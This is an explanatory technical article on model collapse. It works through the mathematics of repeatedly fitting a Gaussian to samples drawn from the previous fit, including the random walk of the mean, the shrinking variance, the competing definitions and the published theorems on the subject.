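# Retraining AI models on their own outputs: what the Gaussian random-walk analysis of model collapse predicts

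## Training on generated data: the setting and the terms

Model collapse is the degradation of AI models over successive rounds of training in which each new model learns, wholly or partly, from data that earlier models produced. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and language models write a growing part of that text, so later models will train on the output of earlier ones. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and supported it with a mathematical analysis of a simple case, in which one fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to the new data, and repeats. The centre of the curve follows a random walk, and its width eventually shrinks to nothing unless the sample size grows fast enough from round to round. Much of the later dispute over whether AI models will degrade concerns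 how to interpret that result and how much of it applies to models more complex than a bell curve.

### Fitting and sampling

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer can draw from. In the usual definition, given by Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, real data come from an unknown distribution, and the model is a distribution with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training, or fitting, uses data to set the parameters so that the model's distribution comes close to the unknown one. Sampling means drawing new data points from the fitted model. A large language model is also such a distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Data produced by a model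 are called synthetic, to distinguish them from real data, which come from the original source, such as human writing.

A finite sample almost never matches the distribution it came from exactly. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so an estimate of the probability of heads from ten tosses is usually wrong. Rare items are affected most, because a sample can miss them entirely. If a phrase occurs in one document in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that estimates probabilities by plain counting then gives the phrase a probability of zero, so no later sample from that model can contain it.

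A Gaussian, or normal distribution, is a bell curve completely determined by its mean and variance. The mean μ is the centre of the curve. The variance σ² is the average squared distance of a data point from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, measures the spread in the same units as the data. About 68% of points fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. For example, if heights in a population are normally distributed with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 95% of people are between 150 and 190 cm tall.

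An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into fitted parameters. The estimator for the mean is the average of the M points in the sample. The estimator for the variance is the sum of the squared distances from that average, divided by M − 1. Dividing by M would give too low a variance on average, because points lie closer to their own average than to the true mean; with ten points the shortfall is 10%. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. Both of these estimators are unbiased.

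An estimate that is right on average is still wrong in nearly every sample. With 100 people, the fitted mean height is typically off by 1 cm (σ divided by the square root of M) and the fitted standard deviation by about 0.7 cm. Halving these errors takes four times as many people. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues with ten million points, the fitted mean was about 0.00025, while the true mean was zero. An error that small matters only if such errors add up.

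### Random walks and drift

A random walk is a quantity that changes by independent random steps. For example, a walker might start at zero and toss a fair coin repeatedly, moving one step right for heads and one step left for tails. Each step is equally likely to go either way, wherever the walker is, so the average position over many walkers stays at zero. But each toss adds 1 to the variance of the position. After 100 tosses the variance is 100, and a typical walker is about 10 steps from the start. After 10,000 tosses the typical distance is about 100 steps.

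Drift is the part of each step that always points the same way. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, each toss moves the walker 0.02 steps to the right on average. Over 100 tosses that makes 2 steps, which is hard to see against a scatter of 10. At 2,500 tosses drift and scatter are equal, at 50 steps each. By 10,000 tosses the drift has reached 200 steps and the scatter only 100. A bias too small to notice at first therefore decides where the walk ends up. (Papers on model collapse often write that a fitted mean "drifts" when they mean only that it wanders. The unbiased Gaussian loop gives the mean no drift in the strict sense.)

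### The loop, and what becomes of the old data

Generation 1 is a model fitted to M points of real data. It produces M new points, generation 2 is a fresh model fitted to those, and the process repeats. The generation number is t, which some papers start at 0. Suppose the first fit to the heights gives a mean of 171 cm instead of the true 170. The second sample scatters around 171, so the second fit is as likely to land above 171 as below it, and nothing pulls it back toward 170. The mean therefore follows a random walk, with each generation's sampling error added to the previous mean. Errors in the spread also carry over, but they multiply instead of adding. If one fitted curve is 7% too narrow, the next is fitted to data drawn from that narrower curve.

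How much of this happens depends on what the loop does with older data. In the version that appeared in the journal *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the source of the next dataset as a mixture of three distributions:

p(next) = α · p(new model) + β · p(previous data) + γ · p(original data)

The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. In the theorems, β and γ are zero, so only the newest model supplies data. The article as first printed had α and γ at zero instead. Taken literally, that removes model output from the loop, so every generation would draw from the same distribution. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected this mistake in March 2025 in *Author Correction*. The article's diagram shows a different arrangement, in which each generation's data are added to the data from the step before.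 The theorems cover only the case where the old data are discarded, not the accumulating data shown in the diagram.

Later authors named the two arrangements. In the replace regime, each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. In the accumulate regime, each generation trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data made since. If every generation adds M points, generation t trains on t × M points, of which M are real. The real share is therefore 1/t, which is 10% at generation 10 and 1% at generation 100, and it approaches zero even though all the real data are kept.

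Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacement with accumulation. Under replacement, every generation trains on the same amount of data, which makes generations easy to compare. The researchers consider accumulation closer to practice, and point to Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first version to 15 trillion for the third. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added an intermediate case, accumulate-subsample, in which the pool keeps growing but each generation trains on a fixed-size random sample from it. They added it because computing budgets may not keep up with the growing amount of synthetic text.

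### Where the claim came from

The 2023 preprint first called the effect "model dementia". According to a post by its authors on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they dropped that name after a colleague whose father had dementia objected. The new name, "model collapse", echoes "mode collapse", an older term for when an image generator produces only a few kinds of output. In the same post, they made their strongest version of the claim, writing that within a few generations "text becomes garbage". *Nature* received the paper on 20 October 2023 and published it online on 24 July 2024.

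The preprint has the one-dimensional Gaussian in its main text. In the *Nature* version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, that case is in the supplement, and the main text has a theorem for Gaussians in any number of dimensions and an experiment on a small language model. In both versions, each generation of the one-dimensional case corresponds to "a new step in a random walk of model parameters".

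Both versions split model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with a much smaller spread. In the preprint's definition of late collapse, the model also blends separate clusters of the data into one another. The *Nature* text omits this.

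Shumailov and colleagues trace the process to three sources of error:

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. They treat it as the primary source, and it disappears as the sample size goes to infinity.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the model family cannot represent the true distribution. One bell curve cannot match data with two humps, however much data there is.
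- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for example from biases in the algorithm that adjusts the parameters or from the choice of the quantity it minimises.

The preprint listed only two sources of error, and its functional approximation error included most of what is now called expressivity error. Limited expressiveness alone cannot make the error grow from one generation to the next. With infinite samples and perfect learning, the single bell curve would misfit the two humps at generation 1, and every later generation would reproduce that curve exactly. Finite sampling, however, adds a new error at every generation. If the real data are Gaussian and the estimators are unbiased, sampling error is the only kind in the loop, which makes this case simple but also unusual.

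### What authors mean by "model collapse"

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 publications on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions in use, many of them never stated outright. Three concern the average error on real data, which statisticians call the population risk, four concern the shape of the distribution, and one concerns what additional data are worth:

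- the average error rises catastrophically, where "catastrophic" often has no definition;
- the average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- the average error grows without bound as the generations pass;
- the variance or diversity of the output shrinks towards zero;
- rare content from the tails of the real data disappears;
- separate clusters in the real data vanish or blur together;
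- the model starts to produce things that the real distribution does not contain;
- the relation between the amount of training data and performance departs from the one that holds for real data.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe two groups that read the same graph correctly but disagreed about whether it showed collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues had repeatedly trained a generator of face images on a mix that included its own output. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group counted this as collapse because the error had gone up. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped going up.

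The Gaussian loop in the replace regime satisfies several of the definitions at once, since its average error grows without bound and its spread vanishes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because the fitted means move away from the true mean, not because the spread vanishes. A remedy for lost tails therefore may not stop the means from moving.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge collapse by an average over possible runs. The theorem in the *Nature* paper covers the error averaged over all possible runs of the training loop. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this average offers limited guidance, because developers train one sequence of models and can't afford to train many and average them. It proposes that a single run collapses if, after enough generations, the model's parameters lie at least some fixed distance from the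 true ones with a probability that approaches 1, even when the samples are very large. Kazdan and colleagues take the word "collapse" literally and reserve it for models that have become useless. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) returns to the list of eight definitions.

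For a Gaussian, the most important senses of "model collapse" are a growing average error, a vanishing spread and the loss of rare values, and we can calculate exactly when each occurs. A large language model has billions of parameters, whereas the Gaussian has two. Its developers may sample from it in ways that favour likely words, people choose which outputs to keep and publish, and its successor trains on text from many models and many human writers. These differences raise the question of which parts of the one-dimensional result also hold for language models.

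## The Gaussian loop step by step: why the average error grows like a random walk

After each round, the fitted mean μₜ and variance σₜ² fully describe the state of the Gaussian loop. The next sample depends only on these two numbers and chance, so *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) treats the sequence of fitted parameters as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Only the sample for generation 1 comes from the real distribution, which has mean μ and variance σ².

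### One round

Suppose generation t learns from Mₜ points, all drawn from the curve of generation t − 1. (For t = 1 that curve is the real one, so μ₀ = μ and σ₀ = σ.) Each point equals μₜ₋₁ + σₜ₋₁ · z, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of Mₜ such draws is again normal, with variance 1/Mₜ. The new fitted mean is therefore

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + σₜ₋₁ · Zₜ / √Mₜ

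where Zₜ is a single standard normal number, fresh in every round. The distances of the points from their average also scale with σₜ₋₁, so the new variance is the old one times a random factor:

σₜ² = σₜ₋₁² · Qₜ, with Qₜ = χ²(Mₜ − 1) / (Mₜ − 1)

Here χ²(k) is a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal variables. Its mean is k and its variance is 2k. There are Mₜ − 1 degrees of freedom because the deviations from a sample's own average always add up to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. The factor Qₜ has mean 1 and variance 2/(Mₜ − 1), so with 100 points it typically lies between 0.86 and 1.14.

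For normally distributed data, Zₜ and Qₜ are independent, so a sample with a high average is no more likely than any other to have an unusually narrow spread. Shumailov and colleagues use this independence to write a point from any generation in terms of independent random variables, two for each round and one for the point itself.

The population has a mean height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each sample contains 100 people. If the first round draws Z = 1 and Q = 0.9, the fitted mean is 171 cm and the variance falls from 100 to 90, which makes the standard deviation 9.5 cm. A second round with Z = −0.5 and Q = 1.1 moves the mean to 170.5 cm and the variance to 99. A third with Z = 1.2 and Q = 0.85, which like the earlier draws are not unusual, gives a mean of 171.7 cm and a standard deviation of 9.2 cm.

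### How far the mean wanders

Given one generation's parameters, the next fitted mean and variance equal the current ones on average, because Zₜ averages 0 and Qₜ averages 1. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Applying the property repeatedly shows that the average of σₜ² over all possible runs of the loop is σ² at every generation.

The variance of the fitted mean now follows from the law of total variance. According to this law, the variance of a quantity has two parts: the average of its variance once some information is known, and the variance of its average once that information is known. Take μₜ as the quantity and the parameters of generation t − 1 as the information. The first part is the average of σₜ₋₁²/Mₜ, which is σ²/Mₜ. The second part is the variance of μₜ₋₁. Each round therefore adds σ²/Mₜ to whatever variance the mean already had, and

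Var(μₜ) = σ² (1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + … + 1/Mₜ)

If every round uses the same sample size M, this equals tσ²/M. *Context Collapse* gives this proof for any number of dimensions, with a covariance matrix in place of σ².

The coin-tossing walker's variance also grew by a fixed amount per step, but the two processes differ slightly. The walker's steps are independent, whereas the length of a step in the Gaussian loop depends on σₜ₋₁, so a run whose curve has become narrow takes smaller steps. Each step is still equally likely to go in either direction, whatever came before, so the steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. If someone knew the true σ and re-estimated only the mean, every step would have the same typical length and the mean would follow a random walk exactly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* extends this analysis to other models with a fixed set of parameters, where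 the length of a step also depends on the sample size.

The square root of t/M gives the typical error of the fitted mean, in units of the original standard deviation:

| Sample size M | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

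When each generation is fitted to M samples, the typical error reaches one original standard deviation after M generations. With samples of 100 people, the fitted mean height is typically off by 3.2 cm after ten generations and 10 cm after a hundred. With samples of 10,000, the typical error after ten generations is only 0.3 cm.

These figures are root-mean-square values over many runs (the square root of the average squared error), and a single run can look different. Shumailov and colleagues simulated the loop once for each of several sample sizes between 100 and 10 million. They found that both the mean and the standard deviation went noticeably wrong unless the samples had at least about 100,000 points. For samples of 100, the table gives an error of 3.2 at generation 1,000, but the error in their plotted run stayed below 1. That is typical, because in most runs the steps shrink as the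 spread shrinks. Much of the average comes from a small number of runs in which the spread stays wide and the mean moves far.

### The variance of a generated point

A point from generation t is Xₜ = μₜ + σₜ · z, with a fresh z. The law of total variance applies again. The average variance within a generation is σ², and the variance of the generation's centre is tσ²/M, so

Var(Xₜ) = σ² (1 + t/M)

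or σ² (1 + 1/M₁ + … + 1/Mₜ) if the sample sizes differ. Shumailov and colleagues state this result only to first order, meaning that they drop terms as small as 1/M² and smaller. They describe the exact expression as "quite clunky" and consider the approximation accurate from about M = 100. Their expression for a point contains square roots of chi-squared variables, whose averages are indeed awkward. But a variance involves only the squares of those roots, and each square averages exactly 1. The dropped terms are therefore zero, and the formula is exact for every sample size from 2 upwards.

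This variance is taken across many separate runs of the loop. If we run 1,000 loops with M = 100 and take one point from each at generation 100, those points have a variance of about 2σ², twice that of the real data. Half of it is the average variance of the fitted curves, and the other half is variation in the fitted means between loops. In a single loop, the second half appears as an offset from the true mean, which doesn't widen that model's output. The variance of Xₜ can therefore grow while the spread within a single run shrinks towards zero.

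The pooled points come from a mixture of Gaussians with different centres and widths, so their distribution is not Gaussian either. Even at generation 1, the few very wide curves give the mixture heavier tails than a Gaussian.

### The expected Wasserstein-2 distance

To express both errors in one number, Shumailov and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance. This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, with longer moves counting more heavily. For two Gaussians in one dimension, its square is simple:

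W₂² = (μₜ − μ)² + (σₜ − σ)²

The average of the first term over all runs is the variance of the fitted mean, tσ²/M. Because σₜ² averages σ², expanding the square in the second term gives an average of 2σ² − 2σ · E[σₜ], where E[σₜ] is the average fitted standard deviation. This would be zero if E[σₜ] stayed at σ.

The average standard deviation shrinks each round, because an unbiased estimate of the variance gives an estimate of the standard deviation that is too low on average. Suppose a fitted variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 1. The square roots are 0.71 and 1.22, which average 0.97. *tail collapse*, a page on gwern.net, points out that the standard deviation function in the programming language R has this downward bias, even though it divides by M − 1 as usual. In the Gaussian loop, each round multiplies the average standard deviation by roughly 1 − 1/(4M), so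 with M = 100 it falls by about 0.25% per round.

While t is much smaller than M, these losses add up to t/(4M), and the spread term is about tσ²/(2M). Together with the mean term this gives the formula in Shumailov and colleagues:

E[W₂²] ≈ (3/2) σ² (1/M₁ + … + 1/Mₜ)

Two thirds of the expected squared distance comes from the mean and one third from the spread. By the paper's calculation, the squared distance also varies from run to run by about as much as its average, so the formula predicts individual runs poorly.

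The approximation fails once t is comparable to M, because the spread term can't keep growing. The average standard deviation can fall no lower than zero, which limits the spread term to 2σ². The mean term has no such limit. For M = 100 and σ = 1, the exact values are:

| Generation | Mean term | Spread term | Exact total | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
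| 100 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.84 | 11.8 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 102 | 150 |

The mean accounts for two thirds of the total at generation 10 and 98% by generation 10,000. Half of the 2σ² limit for the standard deviation's average squared error comes from the runs in which the curve's width shrinks toward zero, since a curve with no width has a squared error of σ². The other half comes from rare runs in which the curve becomes extremely wide. Such runs must exist because the average of σₜ² over all runs remains σ² even as the spread of almost every run goes to zero.

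### Theorem 3.1

The theorem in the main text of the *Nature* paper extends these results to any number of dimensions. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the real data come from some distribution D₀ with non-zero variance, which need not be Gaussian. Each round fits a Gaussian with the unbiased estimators of the mean and the covariance matrix, and draws the next sample from that Gaussian. The sample size is the same in every round, and the earlier data play no further part. The theorem then has two conclusions as the number of generations goes to infinity:

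- the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted Gaussian and D₀ goes to infinity;
- the fitted covariance matrix goes to zero with probability 1.

The first conclusion is about an average over runs, while the second is about almost every individual run. The paper's summary in words combines them into the claim that the approximation moves arbitrarily far from the original and also loses all its variance. A reader could easily conclude that a single model does both, but the average distance can go to infinity without the distance in a typical run doing so.

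The first conclusion follows almost entirely from the variance of the fitted mean. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between any two distributions, Gaussian or not, is at least the squared distance between their means. The average squared error of the fitted mean is t/M times the total variance of the real data (the sum of the variances of all the coordinates), which grows without limit as t increases. The shape of D₀ hardly matters because it affects only the first sample, and all the data from generation 2 onwards are Gaussian.

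The supplement to the paper allows the fitted mean to differ from the sample average by an extra error, as it might if training were imperfect. If the extra error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the sampling error, its average squared size adds to the lower bound on the expected squared distance. A second version allows correlation but requires the extra error to be no larger than a constant divided by M. The lower bound is then reduced by an amount that is small for large samples. Both versions assume that the extra error averages zero, so neither covers a training procedure with a consistent bias.

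Another of the theorem's assumptions, the unbiased estimate of the variance, looks like a technicality but determines the first conclusion. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the parameters that make the sample most probable, divides by M instead of M − 1. With this estimate, each round multiplies the average variance by 1 − 1/M, and the steps of the mean shrink to match. The variance of the fitted mean becomes

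Var(μₜ) = σ² [1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵗ]

which never exceeds σ². With M = 100, the variance of the mean at generation 1,000 is 10σ² if one divides by M − 1, and just under σ² if one divides by M. The expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance then approaches 2σ² instead of infinity. The spread still vanishes, and it does so about twice as fast: in a typical run with M = 100, the variance shrinks by about 2% per round instead of 1%.

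In this loop, the average variance of the fitted curve falls by exactly as much as the variance of the fitted mean rises. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the same identity for a loop that keeps its old data and divides by the number of points when estimating the variance. They summarize earlier work as showing that replacing the data each round makes a model degrade without bound. For a Gaussian, with error measured by the expected Wasserstein-2 distance, this holds for only one of the two standard variance estimators, although they differ by only 1% when M = 100.

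### Information lost through the mean and through the spread

Researchers have disagreed about whether the wandering mean or the shrinking variance causes more of the damage. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the two contribute equally to the loss of information, and that having to estimate the variance doubles the rate of loss compared with an idealised loop where the variance is known. In the Wasserstein-2 result, the mean contributes twice as much as the spread. Both results are correct because the two measures weight the same errors differently.

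The usual measure of lost information is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It gives the information lost, in nats, when one distribution stands in for another, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Let m be the error of the fitted mean in units of σ, and let d be the relative error of the fitted standard deviation, so that d = −0.05 means a curve 5% too narrow. While both errors are small, the two measures are:

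- W₂² = σ² (m² + d²)
- KL ≈ m²/2 + d²

The average of m² is t/M. The average of d² is about t/(2M), because a sample gives a more precise estimate of the standard deviation than of the mean. The error of the mean therefore contributes twice as much to the Wasserstein-2 distance as the error of the standard deviation. The KL divergence gives the error of the mean half the weight, so each error contributes about t/(2M). With M = 100, each adds about 0.05 nats over ten generations.

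If the variance is known, the loss is t/(2M), all from error in the mean. Estimating the variance as well doubles the loss to t/M, but increases the squared Wasserstein-2 distance by only 50%.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two ways of computing it agree only while t is much smaller than M. Suppose first that the original curve stands in for the fitted one. The expected loss is then

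E[KL] = t/(2M) − ½ E[ln(σₜ²/σ²)]

The second term is almost exactly t/(2(M − 1)), because the logarithm turns the product of the factors Q into a sum, and every round contributes the same amount on average. The two terms stay nearly equal at every generation, and for M = 100 they total 1.0 nat at generation 100. If instead the fitted curve stands in for the original, the expected loss at generation 100 is 4.5 nats, with 2.8 from the spread and 1.7 from the mean. A curve that has become too narrow assigns extremely small probabilities to real values far from its centre, which greatly increases this version of the KL divergence. It also increases the loss from any error in the mean, because the same offset is larger relative to a narrower curve.

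The equal split holds for the KL divergence in the early generations, and in one direction of the divergence it also holds later. Other measures can weigh the two errors differently. In the expected Wasserstein-2 distance with unbiased estimators, the error in the mean increasingly dominates over the generations.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* also proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on this rate of information loss. Results for the two variance estimators, which divide by M and by M − 1, are consistent with that. With M = 100, both give an expected loss of 10.1 nats at generation 1,000 when the original curve is used in place of the fitted one. The expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance at that generation does depend on the estimator. It is 11.8σ² with M − 1 and less than 2σ² with M.

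## What happens in a single run: the spread vanishes and the mean stops moving

In the Gaussian loop, the average squared distance from the real distribution goes to infinity, yet the fitted distribution shrinks to a point in almost every run. This is possible because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. Repeated multiplication can keep the average of a quantity constant while its typical value falls towards zero, because the average then depends on very rare runs where the quantity is large.

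### The logarithm of the variance

Taking logarithms turns the product of random factors into a sum:

ln σₜ² = ln σ² + ln Q₁ + ln Q₂ + … + ln Qₜ

With a fixed sample size, the terms are independent and have the same distribution, so the log-variance follows a strict random walk. Unlike the mean, it drifts, and the drift is downward. The factor Q averages 1, but its logarithm averages less than zero because a fall in Q lowers the logarithm by more than an equal rise lifts it. With M = 100, a typical low factor is 0.86 and a typical high one is 1.14. One of each multiplies the variance by 0.98, a loss of about 1% per round.

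The exact drift per round is ψ(k/2) − ln(k/2), and the exact variance of a step is ψ′(k/2). Here k = M − 1, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. *Context Collapse* uses these expressions to prove that the drift is always below −1/k. For large M, the drift is close to −1/M and the step variance is close to 2/M. For M = 100, the drift is −0.0101 and the step variance is 0.0204.

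After t generations, the drift has lowered the log-variance by about t/M, while the random scatter around that value is about √(2t/M). The two are equal at t = 2M. Many runs still have a wider curve than the original well before that point, but few still do long after it.

A sum of many small independent steps is approximately normal, so the variance itself approximately follows a log-normal distribution, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. Gibert (2024), in *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, gives its median as m and its mean as m · exp(s²/2), where s² is the variance of the logarithm. In the Gaussian loop m = σ² · exp(−t/M) and s² = 2t/M, which gives

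- median variance: σ² · exp(−t/M)
- mean variance: σ² · exp(−t/M) · exp(t/M) = σ²

The median falls exponentially, while the mean stays the same. In the height example, with samples of 100 people, the fitted standard deviation starts at 10 cm. In the median run, it falls to about 6 cm by generation 100 and 0.8 cm by generation 500.

### The runs that hold up the average

At generation 500, with M = 100, about 6% of runs have a variance above the original σ², and those runs account for 94% of the average variance across all runs. About one run in 1,300 has a variance more than 150 times the original, and these runs account for half of the average. By generation 1,000, fewer than one run in 250,000 accounts for half of it.

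*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* demonstrates the split between average and typical behaviour with a theorem and a simulation. Its authors, Xu, He and Cheng, simplify the loop by treating the mean as known, so that each round estimates only the variance and has M degrees of freedom instead of M − 1. They prove that the average squared error of the variance is

E[(σₜ² − σ²)²] = σ⁴ · [(1 + 2/M)ᵗ − 1]

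which goes to infinity, while the probability that the variance lies below any fixed positive threshold goes to 1. The growth factor 1 + 2/M is the average of Q².

For the simulation they set M = 100 and σ² = 1, and ran the loop 10,000 times for each of five lengths between 100 and 500 generations. The share of runs with a variance of at most 0.05 rose from about 10% at generation 100 to over 70% at generation 500. The log-variance walk predicts the following values for the same loop:

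| Generation | Median variance | Runs at or below 0.05 | Runs above the original variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 8% | 24% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 31% | 16% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 50% | 11% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 64% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 74% | 6% |

The 74% agrees with the simulation. The 8% is slightly below the reported 10%. With 10,000 runs, chance would explain a gap of only about 0.3 percentage points, so the reported figure was probably rounded roughly.

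At generation 500, the largest variance among the 10,000 runs exceeded 10,000, and the estimated average squared error exceeded 12,000. Most of that estimate came from one run, because a variance of 10,000 gives a squared error of about 100 million, which adds 10,000 to an average over 10,000 runs. Under the log-variance walk, only about one in thirty experiments of this size would include a run with a variance that large, and the largest variance would more often be a little over 1,000.

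Even with that run included, the estimate is below the true average, which is about 20,000 according to the theorem. Half of that average comes from runs with a variance above 2.6 million, and fewer than one run in a billion reaches that level. So a simulation of practical size will nearly always underestimate the average error of a long loop.

### How long the spread takes to vanish

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, by Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, gives an explicit bound on how long a wide curve can survive. For a loop that starts from a curve with standard deviation σ,

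P(σₜ > ε) ≤ (σ/ε) · exp(−t/(4M − 1))

The exponent comes from the average standard deviation, which falls by a fraction of about 1/(4M) per round. Markov's inequality does the rest: a quantity that is never negative exceeds ε with a probability of at most its average divided by ε. It follows that the standard deviation is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

t > (4M − 1) · ln(σ/(εδ))

The waiting time is proportional to the sample size and depends only logarithmically on how narrow the curve has to become. With M = 100, the bound guarantees that after about 2,100 generations at least 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their original standard deviation. The log-variance walk gives about 1,300 generations for the same 95% threshold. The paper leaves the exact collapse time as an open problem, and the walk gives an approximate answer for large samples. The walk also confirms the bound's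 exponential rate, since for t much larger than M the probability that the curve is still wide falls as exp(−t/(4M)), apart from a slowly changing factor.

The same paper proves nearly the same bound for a mixture of two equally weighted bell curves centred at −μ and +μ, using an approximation to the maximum-likelihood estimator. A similar result therefore holds for a distribution with two humps, at least when the model family can represent both.

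Collapse thus takes on the order of M generations. With a million points per generation, the curve would need on the order of a million generations to become noticeably narrow. Over ten generations, the drift lowers the variance by 0.001%, and the random scatter is about 0.4%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice if the estimators are close to optimal.

### Why the mean stops

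The fitted mean moves in smaller steps as the curve narrows. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* plots 25 runs with M = 100, and in every run the standard deviation goes to zero, while the means level off at different values.

The mean of the Gaussian loop converges because its steps shrink exponentially. The paper infers convergence from the spread going to zero, which is not enough by itself. A walk whose steps have lengths 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on also has vanishing steps, but its variance after t steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows without limit, and the walk never settles.

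A short calculation confirms this. The average absolute value of a standard normal number is about 0.80, so the average length of a step is 0.80 times the average of σₜ₋₁, divided by √M. Those averages form a geometric series with ratio of about 1 − 1/(4M), and their sum is

0.80 · 4M · σ/√M ≈ 3.2 σ√M

With M = 100, the mean travels an average of 32σ in total, counting movement in both directions. Because this average is finite, the mean travels a finite distance in almost every run, so it must approach a limit. *Context Collapse* proves this convergence for Gaussians in any number of dimensions by showing that the variances of the remaining steps have a finite sum in almost every run.

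### How far the mean gets

The distribution of the final displacement follows from the variance walk in a few steps. They hold for large M.

Suppose first that the whole sequence of fitted variances is known. The random numbers Zₜ that move the mean are independent of the factors Qₜ that change the variance, so the displacement of the mean is a sum of independent normal steps. It is therefore normal with mean zero and variance

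V = (σ² + σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/M

V differs from run to run, and its distribution determines how far the mean gets. Now measure time in units of M generations, writing s = t/M. The log-variance then drifts down by 1 per unit of time and gains a scatter variance of 2. For large M its path is close to a Brownian motion with drift. (Brownian motion B is the continuous version of a random walk. It starts at zero, and its position after time s is normal with variance s.) The sum turns into an integral over all times from zero to infinity:

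V = σ² ∫ exp(√2 · Bₛ − s) ds

The substitution s = 2u, together with the scaling of Brownian motion, puts this into a standard form:

V = 2σ² ∫ exp(2(Bᵤ − u)) du

Dufresne found the distribution of such integrals, and Matsumoto and Yor (2005) prove it in *Exponential functionals of Brownian motion, I*. For any positive ν, the integral of exp(2(Bᵤ − νu)) has the same distribution as 1/(2γ), where γ is a gamma variable with parameter ν. Here ν = 1, so γ is an exponential variable E with mean 1. The factors of 2 cancel, leaving V = σ²/E.

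The final displacement is therefore σ · N/√E, where N is an independent standard normal number. The ratio N/√E has Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, because that distribution is defined as a standard normal number divided by √(χ²(2)/2), and χ²(2)/2 is exponential with mean 1, like E. The distribution is bell-shaped, with much heavier tails than the normal.

The probability that the mean ends more than x original standard deviations from the truth is

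P(|μ∞ − μ| > xσ) = 1 − x/√(2 + x²)

Setting this to one half gives x = √(2/3), so the median displacement is 0.82σ. About 42% of runs end more than 1σ from the true mean, 18% more than 2σ and 1% more than 10σ. In the height example, the loop ends with everyone the same height, and in half of all runs that height is within 8 cm of the true mean of 170 cm.

The mean's typical final distance from its starting point doesn't depend on the sample size M. A larger M makes each step shorter, but it also keeps the curve wide for longer. The mean takes roughly M random steps of length σ/√M before the curve narrows much, which moves it a distance of about σ. If every generation uses the same amount of data, increasing that amount delays the damage without reducing its final size.

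The heavy tail also explains the infinite average squared error. For large x, the probability above is close to 1/x², which falls too slowly for the average squared displacement to be finite. The average size of the displacement is finite, at 1.41σ.

If the variance estimator divides by M, the log-variance drifts down twice as fast, so the parameter ν is 2 and the median displacement is 0.52σ. The choice of estimator determines whether the average squared displacement stays finite, but it makes much less difference to a typical run.

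### Whether a run that has settled has collapsed

Since the mean and the spread both approach limits, so does the Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted and the original curve. The spread shrinks to zero, so the median final distance is √(2/3 + 1) · σ, or about 1.3σ. *Context Collapse* concludes from this convergence that "model collapse is almost surely averted" if collapse means a diverging distance, though the thesis counts the same loop as collapsed if the term means a vanishing spread.

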